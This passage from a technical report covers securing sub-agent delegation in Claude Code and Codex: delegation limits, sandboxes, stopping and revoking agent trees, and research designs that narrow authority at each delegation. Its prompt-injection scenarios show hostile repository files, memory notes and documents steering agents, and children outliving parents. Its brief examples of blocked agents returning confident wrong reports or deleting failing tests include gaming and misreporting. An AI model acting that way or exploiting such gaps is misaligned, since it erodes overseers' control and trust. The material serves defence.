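Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, so it is debatable whether a log without task messages is sufficient. Vaughan's post quotes a stricter requirement, "full reconstructability of algorithmic decisions", and cites a third-party website for it.

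The claim could become relevant if a company builds Codex's agents into a high-risk system, for example by having them rank applicants directly. Once the duties apply, the company would have to show that its logs make the system traceable enough, and unreadable instructions would make this harder. Whether the logs were sufficient would depend on the particular system, not on the encryption alone.

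Vaughan also cites a 2026 report by FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. The report lists poor auditability as a risk of autonomous agents. Encrypted task messages add to that risk, but listing it doesn't amount to prohibiting a product. A company's own commitments may be stricter than either source. For example, a company that has promised a customer a readable record of every instruction its agents receive can't keep that promise with Codex's encrypted messages alone.

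## Limiting and stopping sub-agents

Limits on what a sub-agent can do still work when nobody can read its task message. Anyone setting up a coding tool has to decide whether agents may delegate, which types of sub-agent they may start, how many layers deep delegation may go, how many sub-agents may run at once, which tools and credentials they get, and which sandbox they run in. Deciding in that order makes sense because a session without delegation needs no depth limit.

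The table shows the controls and defaults for sub-agents, mostly from Anthropic's current guide and the September 2026 version of OpenAI's.

| Choice | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | on; a deny rule for `Agent` turns it off | on; `agents.enabled = false` turns it off |
| Types | all built-in and custom types; a rule such as `Agent(Explore)` blocks one | three built-in types and any custom ones; no documented way to block one |
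| Depth | three layers; `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` | one layer in June 2026; no setting listed in September |
| Running at once | 20; `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS` | no published number (six in June); `agents.max_concurrent_threads_per_session` |
| Tools | nearly all of the main agent's; `tools` and `disallowedTools` | the parent's MCP servers; `mcp_servers` |
| Credentials | no field in the agent file | no field listed |
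| Sandbox | off, and limited to shell commands when on | the parent's; `sandbox_mode` |

### Turning delegation off

In Claude Code, a deny rule for `Agent` removes that tool from the model, and a project's settings can't override the rule. The rule doesn't cover scripted workflows or agent teams (groups of sessions that Claude starts and supervises), which have their own limits. An agent with shell access may also be able to start a second copy of Claude Code as an ordinary program. Preventing all delegation requires blocking each of these routes separately.

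In Codex, setting `agents.enabled = false` disables the tools for starting sub-agents. This is evidently the current control, because version 0.168.0, released in November, warns users who still set the older `features.multi_agent` and directs them to `agents.enabled`. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes OpenAI's notes, describes this change. However, a project's own configuration file can override the user's settings. Codex loads that file once the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, so a trusted repository could presumably turn sub-agents back on.

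Codex also has delegation modes, but accounts of them conflict. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* describes three modes introduced on 22 June: one without sub-agents, one that starts them only on explicit request, and a proactive one in which Codex decides whether to start them. The post calls the setting `delegation` and says that AGENTS.md cannot override the explicit-request mode. But OpenAI's September list of sub-agent settings doesn't include `delegation`, and it says that AGENTS.md can call for delegation.

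In a later post, *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, Vaughan (2026) calls the setting `multiAgentMode` and gives explicit request as the default. He adds that this default instructs the model but does not block the tools. Text that misleads the model could therefore get past it, so `agents.enabled` is the better choice for anyone who needs delegation to stay off.

### Types, depth and number

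A deny rule blocks a type of sub-agent by name, so it doesn't block an agent file in a repository that has a different name and equally broad tools. An allowlist is safer. Claude Code supports one, such as `Agent(reader)`, only when the whole session runs as a named agent. OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe an allowlist for Codex, where a custom agent can also replace a built-in one with the same name.

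Setting Claude Code's depth limit to 1 turns off nesting. If each agent starts three sub-agents, this reduces the tree from 39 sub-agents to three. The main agent can still start dozens directly, one after another. OpenAI's June guide for Codex set the depth to one layer and warned that raising it could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation. The September guide no longer mentions depth, so a team that relies on a single layer should ask a sub-agent to start another and check whether Codex blocks it.

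Claude Code's limit of 20 applies to sub-agents running at the same time, and it has several exemptions:

- It doesn't apply in sessions that use ultracode, one of Claude Code's effort settings.
- A fork that the user starts with `/subtask` takes up a slot, but the limit never blocks it.
- Resuming a finished sub-agent also takes up a slot without checking the limit.
- Workflows and agent teams have separate limits. For workflows, Vaughan (2026) gives 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run.

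There is no limit on the total number of sub-agents a session can run. If all 20 slots stay full and each sub-agent takes, for example, three minutes, 400 sub-agents run in an hour.

The Codex limit counts open sub-agent threads, excluding the main thread. It doesn't apply to sub-agents that OpenAI's servers start. In the Responses API's multi-agent mode, these have their own limit, which is three by default according to *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026). In the hosted Agents API, the program sets the limit with `max_concurrent_subagents`. OpenAI's example sets it to two.

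Codex can also limit the total tokens used by all agents in a session. When the budget runs out, Codex aborts the turn, although a session copied with `codex fork` gets a fresh budget. In Claude Code, `maxTurns` limits how many turns one sub-agent can take, but the parent can resume it afterwards. Both settings help limit runaway costs but do little to prevent damage, because an agent can delete a folder with one short command.

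### Tools and credentials

Tool lists can remove a sub-agent's access to the shell or to an MCP server, with the exceptions described earlier. Neither guide lists a setting that gives each sub-agent its own credentials, so a sub-agent that runs commands can normally use whatever is in the session's environment variables and the developer's home folder.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task needs. Ideally, a separate program called a credential broker issues short-lived tokens on demand, so the agent never holds a long-lived key.

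Sub-agents that share a sandbox can usually reach the same credentials, so the sandbox should hold only credentials that are safe to give the sub-agent most exposed to untrusted input. If one sub-agent reads strangers' bug reports and another deploys to production, they should run in separate sessions with separate sandboxes. Removing the deployment tool from the first sub-agent isn't enough if it can still find the deployment key on disk.

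### Why an operating-system limit is stronger

Suppose a team wants a sub-agent to run tests without using the network. The team could put this in the sub-agent's instructions, but the model might misread them or follow an injected instruction instead. The team could also remove the web tools, but the sub-agent still needs the shell to run the tests, and any test can open a network connection.

A network block in the operating system also applies to the test and to any program the test starts. NVIDIA prefers such limits because, once a tool call starts another program, the coding tool can no longer see or control what that program does.

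A sandbox restricts only the processes that run inside it. NVIDIA warns that many products sandbox only shell commands, while hooks, local MCP servers and scripts in skills run outside. Claude Code's built-in sandbox has this limitation. Running the whole tool in a container isolates these processes too. However, a container usually shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw could escape. A virtual machine protects better against this because it has its own kernel.

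### What a git worktree separates

A worktree is an extra working folder connected to the same git repository. Two sub-agents in separate worktrees can edit their own copies of a file without overwriting each other's work. Conflicts may still appear when someone merges the changes, but git then has both versions.

Claude Code gives a sub-agent its own worktree if the agent file sets `isolation: worktree`. It checks that Bash and PowerShell commands run inside the worktree. For Bash, it also blocks commands that redirect git to the main folder, and refuses a command if it can't verify from the text where git would run.

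None of this stops a sub-agent from reading secrets or using the network. The sub-agent still runs under the developer's account, so without a sandbox it can read an SSH key in the home folder and connect to any server the developer can reach. A new worktree normally lacks untracked files such as `.env`, where developers often keep passwords, but the sub-agent can still read those files in the original checkout.

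The `isolation` field can also fail to take effect. If agent teams are on and Claude names a new sub-agent, the sub-agent can start as a team member and work in the main session's folder, even though its file sets `isolation: worktree`. Anthropic says this doesn't happen when Claude passes the isolation setting in the call that starts the sub-agent. Developers who rely on worktrees should keep agent teams off or check which folder each sub-agent that edits files is using.

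### Measured costs and known failures

There are few good measurements of the overhead of sandboxing. NVIDIA says the overhead of virtualization is often modest compared with the time spent on model calls, which is plausible, but gives no figures. The burden on users is easier to estimate. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, only about 7% of actions needed to go beyond the sandbox.

Sandboxes can also break ordinary work. Codex 0.169.0, released on 13 November, fixed faults in how the Windows sandbox handled some quoted paths and certain PowerShell sessions. A developer who hits such errors may well switch to full access, and Codex then applies that setting to every new sub-agent.

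Version 0.170.0, released on 18 November, fixed a more serious failure that directly affected sub-agents, in which permission updates and child threads lost existing sandbox restrictions. Releasebot's copy of the notes doesn't specify which restrictions were lost or how often. The titles of the linked changes mention converting older sandbox settings and processing permission updates, so the fault may have appeared mainly when permissions changed. The *Ring-0 by Default* tests evidently didn't reveal it, since sub-agents in those tests could write outside the project exactly when their parents could.

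Anyone relying on the Codex sandbox should therefore use version 0.170.0 or later. A useful test is to change the session's permissions partway through, start a new sub-agent, and have it try to create an empty file outside the project.

### A policy for reading an untrusted repository

Suppose a developer wants to know what a stranger's repository does before installing it. The agent only has to read files, so the policy can be strict.

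| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | disposable virtual machine | disposable virtual machine |
| Repository's own configuration | renamed or removed | renamed or removed, folder left untrusted |
| Delegation | off | off |
| Tools or sandbox | Read, Grep and Glob only | read-only sandbox |
| Approval requests | denied automatically | denied automatically |
| Credentials | a temporary login for the model | a temporary login for the model |
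| Network | model provider only | model provider only, web search off |
| Persistent memory | off | off |

The virtual machine limits the damage if every other setting fails, and deleting it removes anything an agent left on it. Before starting the tool, the developer should rename the configuration files and folders in the copy of the repository. For Claude Code, these are the `.claude` folder, `.mcp.json`, and every CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md file. They can contain hooks, MCP servers and instructions, which the tool would treat as configuration. The agent can still read the renamed copies as ordinary files.

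This preparation matters most in unattended runs. Anthropic says Claude Code automatically trusts hooks in settings files when it runs non-interactively, so a repository's hook could run a script even though the model has no shell. By contrast, since version 0.169.0, Codex's non-interactive command, `codex exec`, has disabled a project's configuration and MCP servers in an untrusted folder, even when the user chooses a sandbox that permits writing.

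Delegation is off because reading rarely requires it and each sub-agent gives a hostile instruction another chance to work. Turning it off also leaves the reviewer only one transcript to check. In Claude Code, the developer can define an agent on the command line with only the three reading tools and run the whole session as that agent. The agent cannot start sub-agents with the `Agent` tool because that tool is not in its list.

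If the repository is too large for one context window, the developer can allow a single reader type with the same three tools, set the depth to 1 and deny forks. The readers' reports may still contain hostile text, so the main agent shouldn't have broader tools than the readers do.

The tool should deny approval requests automatically, because a request to write or connect is unexpected in this job and a tired user might accept it. Claude Code does this in dontAsk mode. The tool needs the model login, so the login should have a low spending limit and expire soon. Limiting the network to the model provider prevents most ways of sending data elsewhere. This job doesn't require web search, which OpenAI warned in March can also bring in injected instructions. Turning memory off prevents the agent from saving hostile text as a note for a later session.

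At the end, the developer reads the agent's answer as text. Passing the answer directly to an agent with access to other projects would undo much of the separation.

### A policy for editing a trusted repository

If a team wants agents to fix bugs in its own repository, too strict a policy would make the tool useless. This example policy therefore allows delegation and editing but limits both.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
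|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 1, confirmed by a test |
| Running at once | 4 | 4 |
| Readers | Read, Grep and Glob | read-only sandbox |
| Writers | one worktree each | one writer at a time |
| Sandbox | on, with writes limited to the working folders | writes limited to the project |
| Network | package registry only | off, with approved exceptions |
| Agent configuration | no agent may edit it | no agent may edit it |
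| Credentials | short-lived, for this repository only | short-lived, for this repository only |
| Pushes and deployments | ask a person | ask a person |

One layer of sub-agents is enough for most bug fixes, and every sub-agent then reports directly to the main agent. The limit of four sub-agents is an untested judgment. A developer can probably follow permission requests from four sub-agents, but probably not from 20. The limit also caps how many agents somebody has to stop in an emergency.

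Sub-agents that only search and review have no write access because they don't need it. In Claude Code, each sub-agent that edits files works in its own worktree, and the developer merges the results. OpenAI's guide describes no equivalent setting for Codex sub-agents, so having them write one at a time is the simplest way to avoid conflicts.

The sandbox is necessary because even a trusted repository depends on packages written by strangers, and its tests run that code. Codex already comes close to this policy. In March, OpenAI recommended write access to the working folder for projects under version control and read-only access for other folders. In Claude Code, users have to turn the sandbox on. To fully cover hooks and MCP servers, they can run the whole tool in a container.

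Blocking changes to agent configuration prevents one sub-agent from giving the next one more access. Claude Code detects an edited agent file within a few seconds and uses it for the next delegation, without a restart. NVIDIA recommends letting only a person change these files, by editing them directly, with no exceptions through approval prompts. A deny rule stops Claude Code's own editing tools from changing the files, but stopping shell commands from doing so requires the sandbox or file permissions.

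A sub-agent's credentials should allow access to the repository it is working on but not to production, so that a leaked token gives an attacker only limited access. Pushes and deployments need a person's approval each time because they affect other people. NVIDIA likewise advises against remembering approvals for actions that cross the sandbox's limits, since an attacker could use the same permission later.

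### Stopping the whole tree

If a sub-agent starts deleting files or contacting an unfamiliar server, the person at the keyboard should do the following:

1. Interrupt the main agent so that it can't start replacements.
2. Stop the sub-agents from the top of the tree down, because a parent could replace a child that stops first.
3. Find and end any commands that are still running.
4. Make sure nothing can resume the stopped agents.
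5. Revoke every credential that an agent in the tree could have read.
6. Inspect agent files, settings and persistent memory before starting another session.

If the tool runs in a virtual machine, disconnecting the machine from the network and pausing it is faster than working through the first three steps and also preserves the evidence. If someone may have stolen a credential, a second person should start revoking credentials immediately.

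To stop a sub-agent in Claude Code, the user selects it in the panel or in `/tasks` and presses `x`. A row marked `(+2)` has two descendants in the panel, and these may still be running. In Codex, the controls depend on the client. In a code editor, a panel can stop all running sub-agents if it is available. In the terminal and the desktop app, OpenAI tells users to ask Codex to stop them, which sends the request through a model that may be part of the problem. In an emergency, it is safer to end the Codex process and then check the operating system's process list.

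### Why children can outlive a parent

The parent–child link records which agent started which, but a child can keep running after its parent finishes. In an interactive terminal session, a Claude Code sub-agent waits for its own background sub-agents before it finishes. In unattended runs with fork mode off, it doesn't wait. A child still running when its parent finishes continues and reports to the main agent.

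Anthropic's guide doesn't specify whether stopping a parent with `x` also stops its children, so the user should check every row. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (III)* describes each Codex sub-agent as a persistent thread in a tree that belongs to the whole session, not as a temporary call inside the parent. So it would be unsafe to assume that ending the parent's turn ends its children's work.

Shell commands can outlast the agents that started them. In Claude Code, a background sub-agent can end its turn while a command is still running, and Claude Code notifies the sub-agent when the command finishes. The process list shows commands running on the local machine but not builds or deployments they started on other servers, so the user has to check those servers too.

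### Preventing resumption

Claude Code treats a stop by the user differently from a stop by the model:

| How the sub-agent ended | Can a message from Claude restart it? |
|---|---|
| It finished its task | yes, except for Explore and Plan |
| It reached its turn limit | yes |
| Claude stopped it with the `TaskStop` tool | yes, once the stopped run has exited |
| The user stopped it with `x`, or a program sent `stop_task` | no; Claude Code refuses the message |
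| The user stopped it and later resumed it by typing in its transcript | yes |

This distinction makes sense because a model may stop a sub-agent to redirect it, while a user's stop should override the model's plan. Other sub-agents with the `SendMessage` tool can also restart a finished sub-agent, which brings back any hostile text it has read.

Anthropic's wording leaves unclear when Claude can restart a sub-agent that the user has stopped. Anthropic says that the user can resume the sub-agent while its row is in the panel, and that "after that" Claude can restart it again. This probably means after the user has resumed it, but it could mean after the row disappears, which happens in 30 seconds. The safe course is to end the session and start a new one rather than resume the old one, because resuming makes the old session's sub-agents available again. If the session has to continue, a deny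 rule for `SendMessage` removes the tool that restarts sub-agents, but it also prevents the main agent from sending them corrections.

Quitting the Codex desktop app does not reliably stop a run. Since 10 November, the app has automatically resumed local chats when it reopens after a quit or crash, but only if they were active within the previous day, are still interrupted and belong to the account now signed in. An earlier update, on 31 October, had the app ask the user whether to resume or stay paused. It is unclear from OpenAI's notes whether a chat that the user deliberately stopped counts as interrupted, so it is worth disconnecting the network before reopening the app.

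Archiving a chat can be undone too. Since version 0.166.0, unarchiving a parent has also restored its descendants' threads. Nothing in the notes indicates that these threads start working again, but someone who reopens the parent to investigate should check them.

### Revoking credentials and checking what remains

Stopping an agent doesn't invalidate copied tokens. The user has to revoke them with the services that issued them, starting with tokens that can change shared systems. To find exposed secrets, the user can start with the common locations NVIDIA lists, which are environment variables, the `~/.aws` folder, `.env` files and SSH keys. The user should also check the logins of connected MCP servers.

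A transcript can show that an agent read a secret, but a script could have read one without the transcript recording it. It is therefore safer to revoke every credential the agent tree could reach than only those it is known to have used. The service's audit log can then show whether anyone used a credential before it was revoked.

Next come the files that could influence a later session. The reviewer should save copies as evidence before changing them.

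| What to check | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code agent files | `.claude/agents/` in the project and the home folder | a changed file can give the next sub-agent more access |
| Codex agent files | `.codex/agents/` in the project and the home folder | new sessions load them |
| Settings, hooks, skills and MCP configuration | the project and the home folder | some can run programs automatically |
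| Instruction files | CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, including in subfolders | later agents treat them as instructions |
| Claude Code's memory for sub-agents | `.claude/agent-memory/`, `.claude/agent-memory-local/` and `~/.claude/agent-memory/` | part of it enters the system prompt |
| Worktrees | the list from `git worktree list` | Claude Code deletes only unchanged ones automatically |

Git can show what changed in the project's tracked files, but files in the home folder usually have no such history, so the reviewer has to compare them with a backup or read them in full.

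Each time a sub-agent with memory starts, Claude Code adds the first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first, of the `MEMORY.md` file in the sub-agent's memory folder to the system prompt. A hostile note there could affect every later run of that sub-agent. Anthropic recommends storing this memory in the project by default so that a team can share it through version control. If someone has already committed the note, colleagues may have copies, which they need to remove before starting the sub-agent again.

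## Authorization designs that narrow authority at each delegation

Limits set by hand work well for a predictable job, such as reading a stranger's repository. They work less well for a growing delegation tree, because the agents decide during the run which sub-agents to start and what each should do. Researchers have therefore proposed designs in which software determines a sub-agent's authority when its parent starts it.

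### The central rule

Most of these designs build on one rule. A sub-agent's authority must be no greater than the overlap of its parent's authority and its task's needs:

A(child) ⊆ A(parent) ∩ N(task)

A(child) is the set of actions the sub-agent may take, A(parent) is the set its parent may take, and N(task) is the set the task requires. A(parent) ∩ N(task) is the set of actions in both A(parent) and N(task), and ⊆ means that every action in A(child) must also be in that set.

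Suppose a main agent is allowed to read and write the project's files, run shell commands and use the network. It starts a sub-agent called debugger to find out why a test fails. Debugger then needs a third agent, searcher, to look up an error message on the web. Shell commands run in a sandbox without network access, so permission to run them doesn't let an agent use the network.

| Sub-agent | Parent's authority | Task's needs | Most it may have |
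|---|---|---|---|
| debugger, started by the main agent | read, write, shell, network | read, shell | read, shell |
| searcher, started by debugger | read, shell | network | nothing |
| searcher, started by the main agent | read, write, shell, network | network | network |

The debugger can't give the searcher network access because it has none itself. It has to report that it needs a search, and the main agent can then start the searcher directly. This takes an extra step, but it stops a hijacked debugger from launching a helper with rights the debugger itself lacks.

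If every delegation follows the rule, authority cannot grow as it passes down the tree. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves this by induction for skills that call other skills. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar result for delegated grants, provided software verifies a credential at every step. Both proofs concern A(parent) and do not show how to work out N(task), which is the harder part.

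As *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out, permission to read one customer's case is narrower than permission to read all support records, but software can check this only if someone has defined how to compare the two. In the earlier example, permission to run `npm test` only looked narrower than access to the whole shell. *AOS* also requires the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent has left, so a parent with $10 left can't start three sub-agents at once with $10 each.

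### How two permitted agents can leak a secret

The rule limits each agent separately, so two agents can together leak data that neither could leak alone. Suppose debugger reads a file of passwords while checking the configuration, and its report quotes an error message that contains the database password. The main agent copies the message into searcher's task, and searcher sends it to a search engine. Neither agent exceeded its permissions, which let debugger read the file but not send the password out, and let searcher send queries but not read the file.

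This example needs no attacker, although an attacker could cause the same thing deliberately with an injected instruction. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), discussing companies that share data, explains that a ceiling limits what a sub-agent can obtain from the authorization system but not what it can learn from its parent.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) tries to close the gap by checking combinations of actions. Its fairly demanding threat model assumes an attacker who can, throughout a session, put text in front of an agent, take full control of one participant (a sub-agent, a tool server or even the main agent), and learn from which actions fail. The attacker can't break into the software that makes and enforces authorization decisions, forge signatures, or act across sessions. The authorization software treats everything agents write, including task messages and reports, as data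 that can never grant permission.

Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may touch (D), and the combinations of action types that nobody may complete in the session (X). When a parent delegates, a gateway outside the model combines the parent's scope with the scope for the sub-agent's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

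Each delegation can therefore only narrow permissions and add prohibitions. The gateway also records the action types used in the session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination, which Muruaga calls composition closure. If "read a secret" and "send data outside" form a prohibited pair, the gateway records debugger's read and later refuses searcher's web request, even though searcher's own rights allow it.

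The gateway compares types of action and doesn't track the data, so it would refuse the search even if the query contained no password. If it put all file reading into one type, nearly every coding session would lose network access after opening its first file. A coding tool would need a separate type for reading secrets, and someone would have to decide which files count as secret.

### Blast radius and the two proofs

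Muruaga also limits how much damage an agent could do if an attacker took it over. Every resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, which depends on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to undo, and how sensitive the data is. Every agent p has a limit, from which the gateway subtracts what it and the agents above it have already used. In simplified notation, the agent's maximum blast radius is the set of resources it can still reach:

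BR(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ limit(p) − used(p)}

By default, each agent's limit is 70% of its parent's. If the main agent has an unused limit of 1, it can reach a production database with an illustrative score of 0.88, but a sub-agent in the first layer, with a limit of 0.7, can't. Sub-agents in the second layer, where the limit is 0.49, can still reach a shared team document with a score of 0.40, but those in the third, where the limit is 0.343, can't.

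Muruaga proves that an agent's blast radius is never larger than its parent's (blast radius monotonicity). This holds because both the permitted resources and the remaining limit can only shrink with each delegation. The proof assumes that a sub-agent inherits its parent's usage so far. It compares agents along a single chain, so it doesn't limit what several siblings could do together.

Under the other theorem, composition soundness, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. If an outcome requires two particular actions and that pair is on the list, the gateway refuses whichever comes later. This holds only if the list covers every prohibited outcome and stays fixed during the session. The gateway also has to check actions one at a time. Otherwise, two sub-agents acting at the same moment could each pass the check before the other's action is added to the history.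 The reasoning is sound but follows almost directly from these assumptions, so in practice the protection depends on the quality of the list.

### What the experiments found and what the design costs

Muruaga tested the design on three public sets of attacks. In the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate call in 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, so these results don't depend on whether the attack would have led the model to make that call.

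| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success without the defense | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | stealthy | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo | sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

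The design works very well against attacks that need two actions but much less well against harm from a single permitted action. It also depends heavily on the list being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%.

These results provide little evidence about delegation. Cai and colleagues point out that AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench test single agents. Only the 99 further scenarios that Muruaga designed involved chains of two to eight delegations, and all gave the expected result. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and Slack, but not software development. Progent, an existing system that restricts an agent's tool calls, also stopped every attack in a direct comparison and completed slightly more tasks.

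The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Across 949 AgentDojo pairs, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated a person approving them. On an idle laptop, 99% of the checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds, excluding network delays and the model's time. Someone also has to write the list, which had three to nine prohibited pairs per domain and up to eight longer sequences.

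The history starts over with each session. In one of Muruaga's own attacks, an agent reads the data in one session and sends it in another, and the gateway allows both. A coding agent could move a password between sessions in the same way, using a project file or its persistent memory.

### A registry that fixes rights at the start

Cai and colleagues, who found the four flaws in OpenClaw, propose a central capability registry. It would work like this:

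1. When a parent starts sub-agent b, it registers b's role, ρ(b).
2. The registry stores φ(b), the tools and services for that role, and κ(b), the structural actions b may take, such as starting or stopping agents.
3. It refuses any right that the parent doesn't have.
4. Before each call, an enforcement point asks the registry, which permits only what is on b's lists.
5. Neither list can change while b exists.

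This design uses the role of a sub-agent b as a proxy for its task, so the role's resource list, τ(ρ(b)), is an estimate of N(task). By the soundness theorem, b can reach only the resources on that list, Access(b) ⊆ φ(b) = τ(ρ(b)), and can take only the structural actions in κ(b).

The theorem assumes that every call passes through the enforcement point and that nobody has tampered with the registry. The first assumption can fail, as in CVE-2026-44997, where OpenClaw had a second way of starting agents that skipped the limits. The theorem also takes τ as given. If an administrator lists the unrestricted shell under the role "tester", a tester can run any command and the theorem still holds. The parent registers the role, so a hijacked parent could choose the broadest one it can grant.

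Fixed lists prevent an injected instruction from gaining new rights for a running sub-agent, but the user also can't remove rights without stopping the sub-agent and starting another. The rule for stopping agents needs an exception too. As written, the registry lets an agent stop only its own children, so the main agent couldn't stop a grandchild in an emergency, even though the researchers' first invariant allows it.

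### Tokens compared with a live record

Many online services already handle delegation with OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize an application without sharing a password. The application receives a token that lists what the application may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that this suits agents poorly because a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it. If a coding agent hands part of a developer's job to a ticketing agent, the chain needs several nested tokens, which stay the same even when circumstances change.

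Muruaga notes that an OAuth extension called Token Exchange can record a whole chain of parties acting for one another. But it doesn't calculate a narrower set of rights at each step.

Ibrahim and Li replace the fixed list with a live graph of who has delegated to whom. An agent may open a file only if, at that moment, an unbroken chain of delegations leads to it from a person with access to the file, and it has an active session in the file's project. Removing one link cuts off every agent that depends on it. In tests on synthetic data modeled on Google Drive and Slack, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, even with about 786,000 relationships in the graph. The mean check time rose to as much as 2.2 times that of the same system without agents, so a minority of checks were much slower.

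In their example, Alice delegates to a coding assistant's planner, which gives one sub-agent permission to read documents and another permission to change the repository. A malicious document contains an instruction to push code to production. The system stops the document-reading agent from pushing the code itself because it lacks that permission. But if it reports to the planner that the code needs pushing, the planner can delegate the push to the other sub-agent, with a valid chain of delegation back to Alice.

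The researchers' soundness theorem is also weaker than the central rule. It guarantees only that an agent's access traces back to some authorized person, so a sub-agent could have access that its parent lacks, as long as the person has it. Ibrahim and Li leave the definition of "narrower" to whoever writes the policy.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, keeps tokens but lets each holder restrict them further. A parent agent might pass on access to a Google Drive server, limited to reading one project folder, and the sub-agent could pass on even less. The design builds on two existing token formats, macaroons and Biscuit. A macaroon carries a chain of added restrictions, while a Biscuit token carries signed blocks that a service can check offline (*Vouchsafe*, 2026). The DeepMind paper also proposes a separate permission to pass rights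 on, since an agent may be competent to use a tool but not to judge who else should have it. It presents the tokens as an illustration and reports no tests.

A live graph makes it easy to withdraw rights but requires a central service that answers every query. Tokens can work without that service, but a disconnected sub-agent may not receive notice that its rights have ended. *AOS* therefore recommends short-lived grants for risky actions, with an online check. *AGENTCAP* (2026) checks every link in the chain for revocation and never reuses an earlier result. Checking the chain is unlikely to be too slow. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report on another system, cA2A, in which it took about 0.22 milliseconds per link.

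### Separate identities and signed delegation records

In the hypothetical case of the changed deployment settings, external logs would show the developer and all four agents as one person. Ibrahim and Li want each agent to have its own identity, so that it acts for the user without appearing to be the user.

Signed records could show how each agent got its authority. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each record identifies the delegating and receiving agents and lists the permitted actions, the purpose in words, the policy limits and the expiry time. It also contains a signature and the previous record's hash (a short fingerprint), which links the records into a chain that must begin with a person. If anyone alters a record in the middle, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

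In the invented case, the chain would run from the developer through the main agent, upgrade-lead and test-fixer to config-editor. An auditor could use it to check whether upgrade-lead passed on permission to change deployment settings, without matching IDs across transcripts. If a cloud service stored the chain with each request, its log would also identify the agent. If the permitted actions had excluded the deployment folder, config-editor's edit would have failed.

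A signature shows only that someone used a particular key. Agents running under one user account can often read each other's files, so the host would have to keep the keys where no agent can reach them. Muruaga adds that a chain of fingerprints doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted the latest entries unless the newest fingerprint is also stored elsewhere.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent sign a summary of its sub-agents' work and pass it up the delegation chain. The signature would show which agent vouched for a result, but a signed report can still be wrong, and recipients might trust it too much because it is signed, as may have happened with proven labels in the TrustFork tests.

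### Three practical objections

**Task needs are hard to predict.** If software underestimates N(task), the job fails, perhaps without visible signs. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents on command-line tasks under increasingly strict security policies. When a policy blocked them, the agents tended to run out of time or produce wrong solutions instead of stopping early. A blocked sub-agent might therefore return a confident report on work it couldn't do properly.

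*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) measures which permissions a task needs by removing one at a time and running the same task with and without it. If the functional tests pass both times, the task didn't need that permission. The evaluation takes about 44 seconds and costs $0.22 per rule file. At that rate, evaluating each of 39 sub-agents in turn would take almost half an hour and cost about $8.60. This is reasonable for a nightly job but not for a one-off investigation, which usually also lacks tests to define success.

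**Shell access is hard to restrict finely.** The central rule works best when each right can be granted separately, but a shell grants many at once. Muruaga's design assigns each tool to one type of action, but a single shell tool can read, delete or upload a file. The registry that Cai and colleagues propose would have stopped their disguised audio file by denying the shell to a sub-agent that didn't need it, but a sub-agent that runs tests does need the shell.

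It seems more workable to define authority by which folders a process can write to and which servers it can reach, and to have the operating system enforce those limits. Each sub-agent would then need its own sandbox, with no more access than its parent's, because a sandbox shared by the whole session can't give a sub-agent less access than its parent.

**Rules can't ensure that a permitted action serves the user.** In Muruaga's AgentDojo tests, 18 attacks succeeded despite the defense, and 14 of them used a type of action that the user's task also required. Most of these created an unwanted calendar event. In a coding tool, a sub-agent with permission to edit tests could delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

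*DelegateGuard* (2026) adds a purpose to each grant, along with the kinds of data, operations and destinations it covers. In its example, an agent that summarizes contracts can start a formatter that returns text only to the user, and a request to add an outside web address as a destination fails before the formatter receives any work. This usefully limits where data can go, but the purpose "fix the failing tests" would cover both repairing the code and deleting the tests, so someone still has to review the change.

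### Which designs run in a coding tool

| Design | What exists | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| CapScope, from *Authority Is Not a String* | working implementation | Pi, an open-source toolkit |
| Muruaga's gateway | Python implementation with benchmark tests | none reported |
| Ibrahim and Li's graph | working policies, tested on synthetic data | a written example only |
| Agent-Native Runtime | prototype for general agent applications | none reported |
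| Cai and colleagues' registry | description and theorem | none |
| Tomašev and colleagues' tokens | proposal | none |

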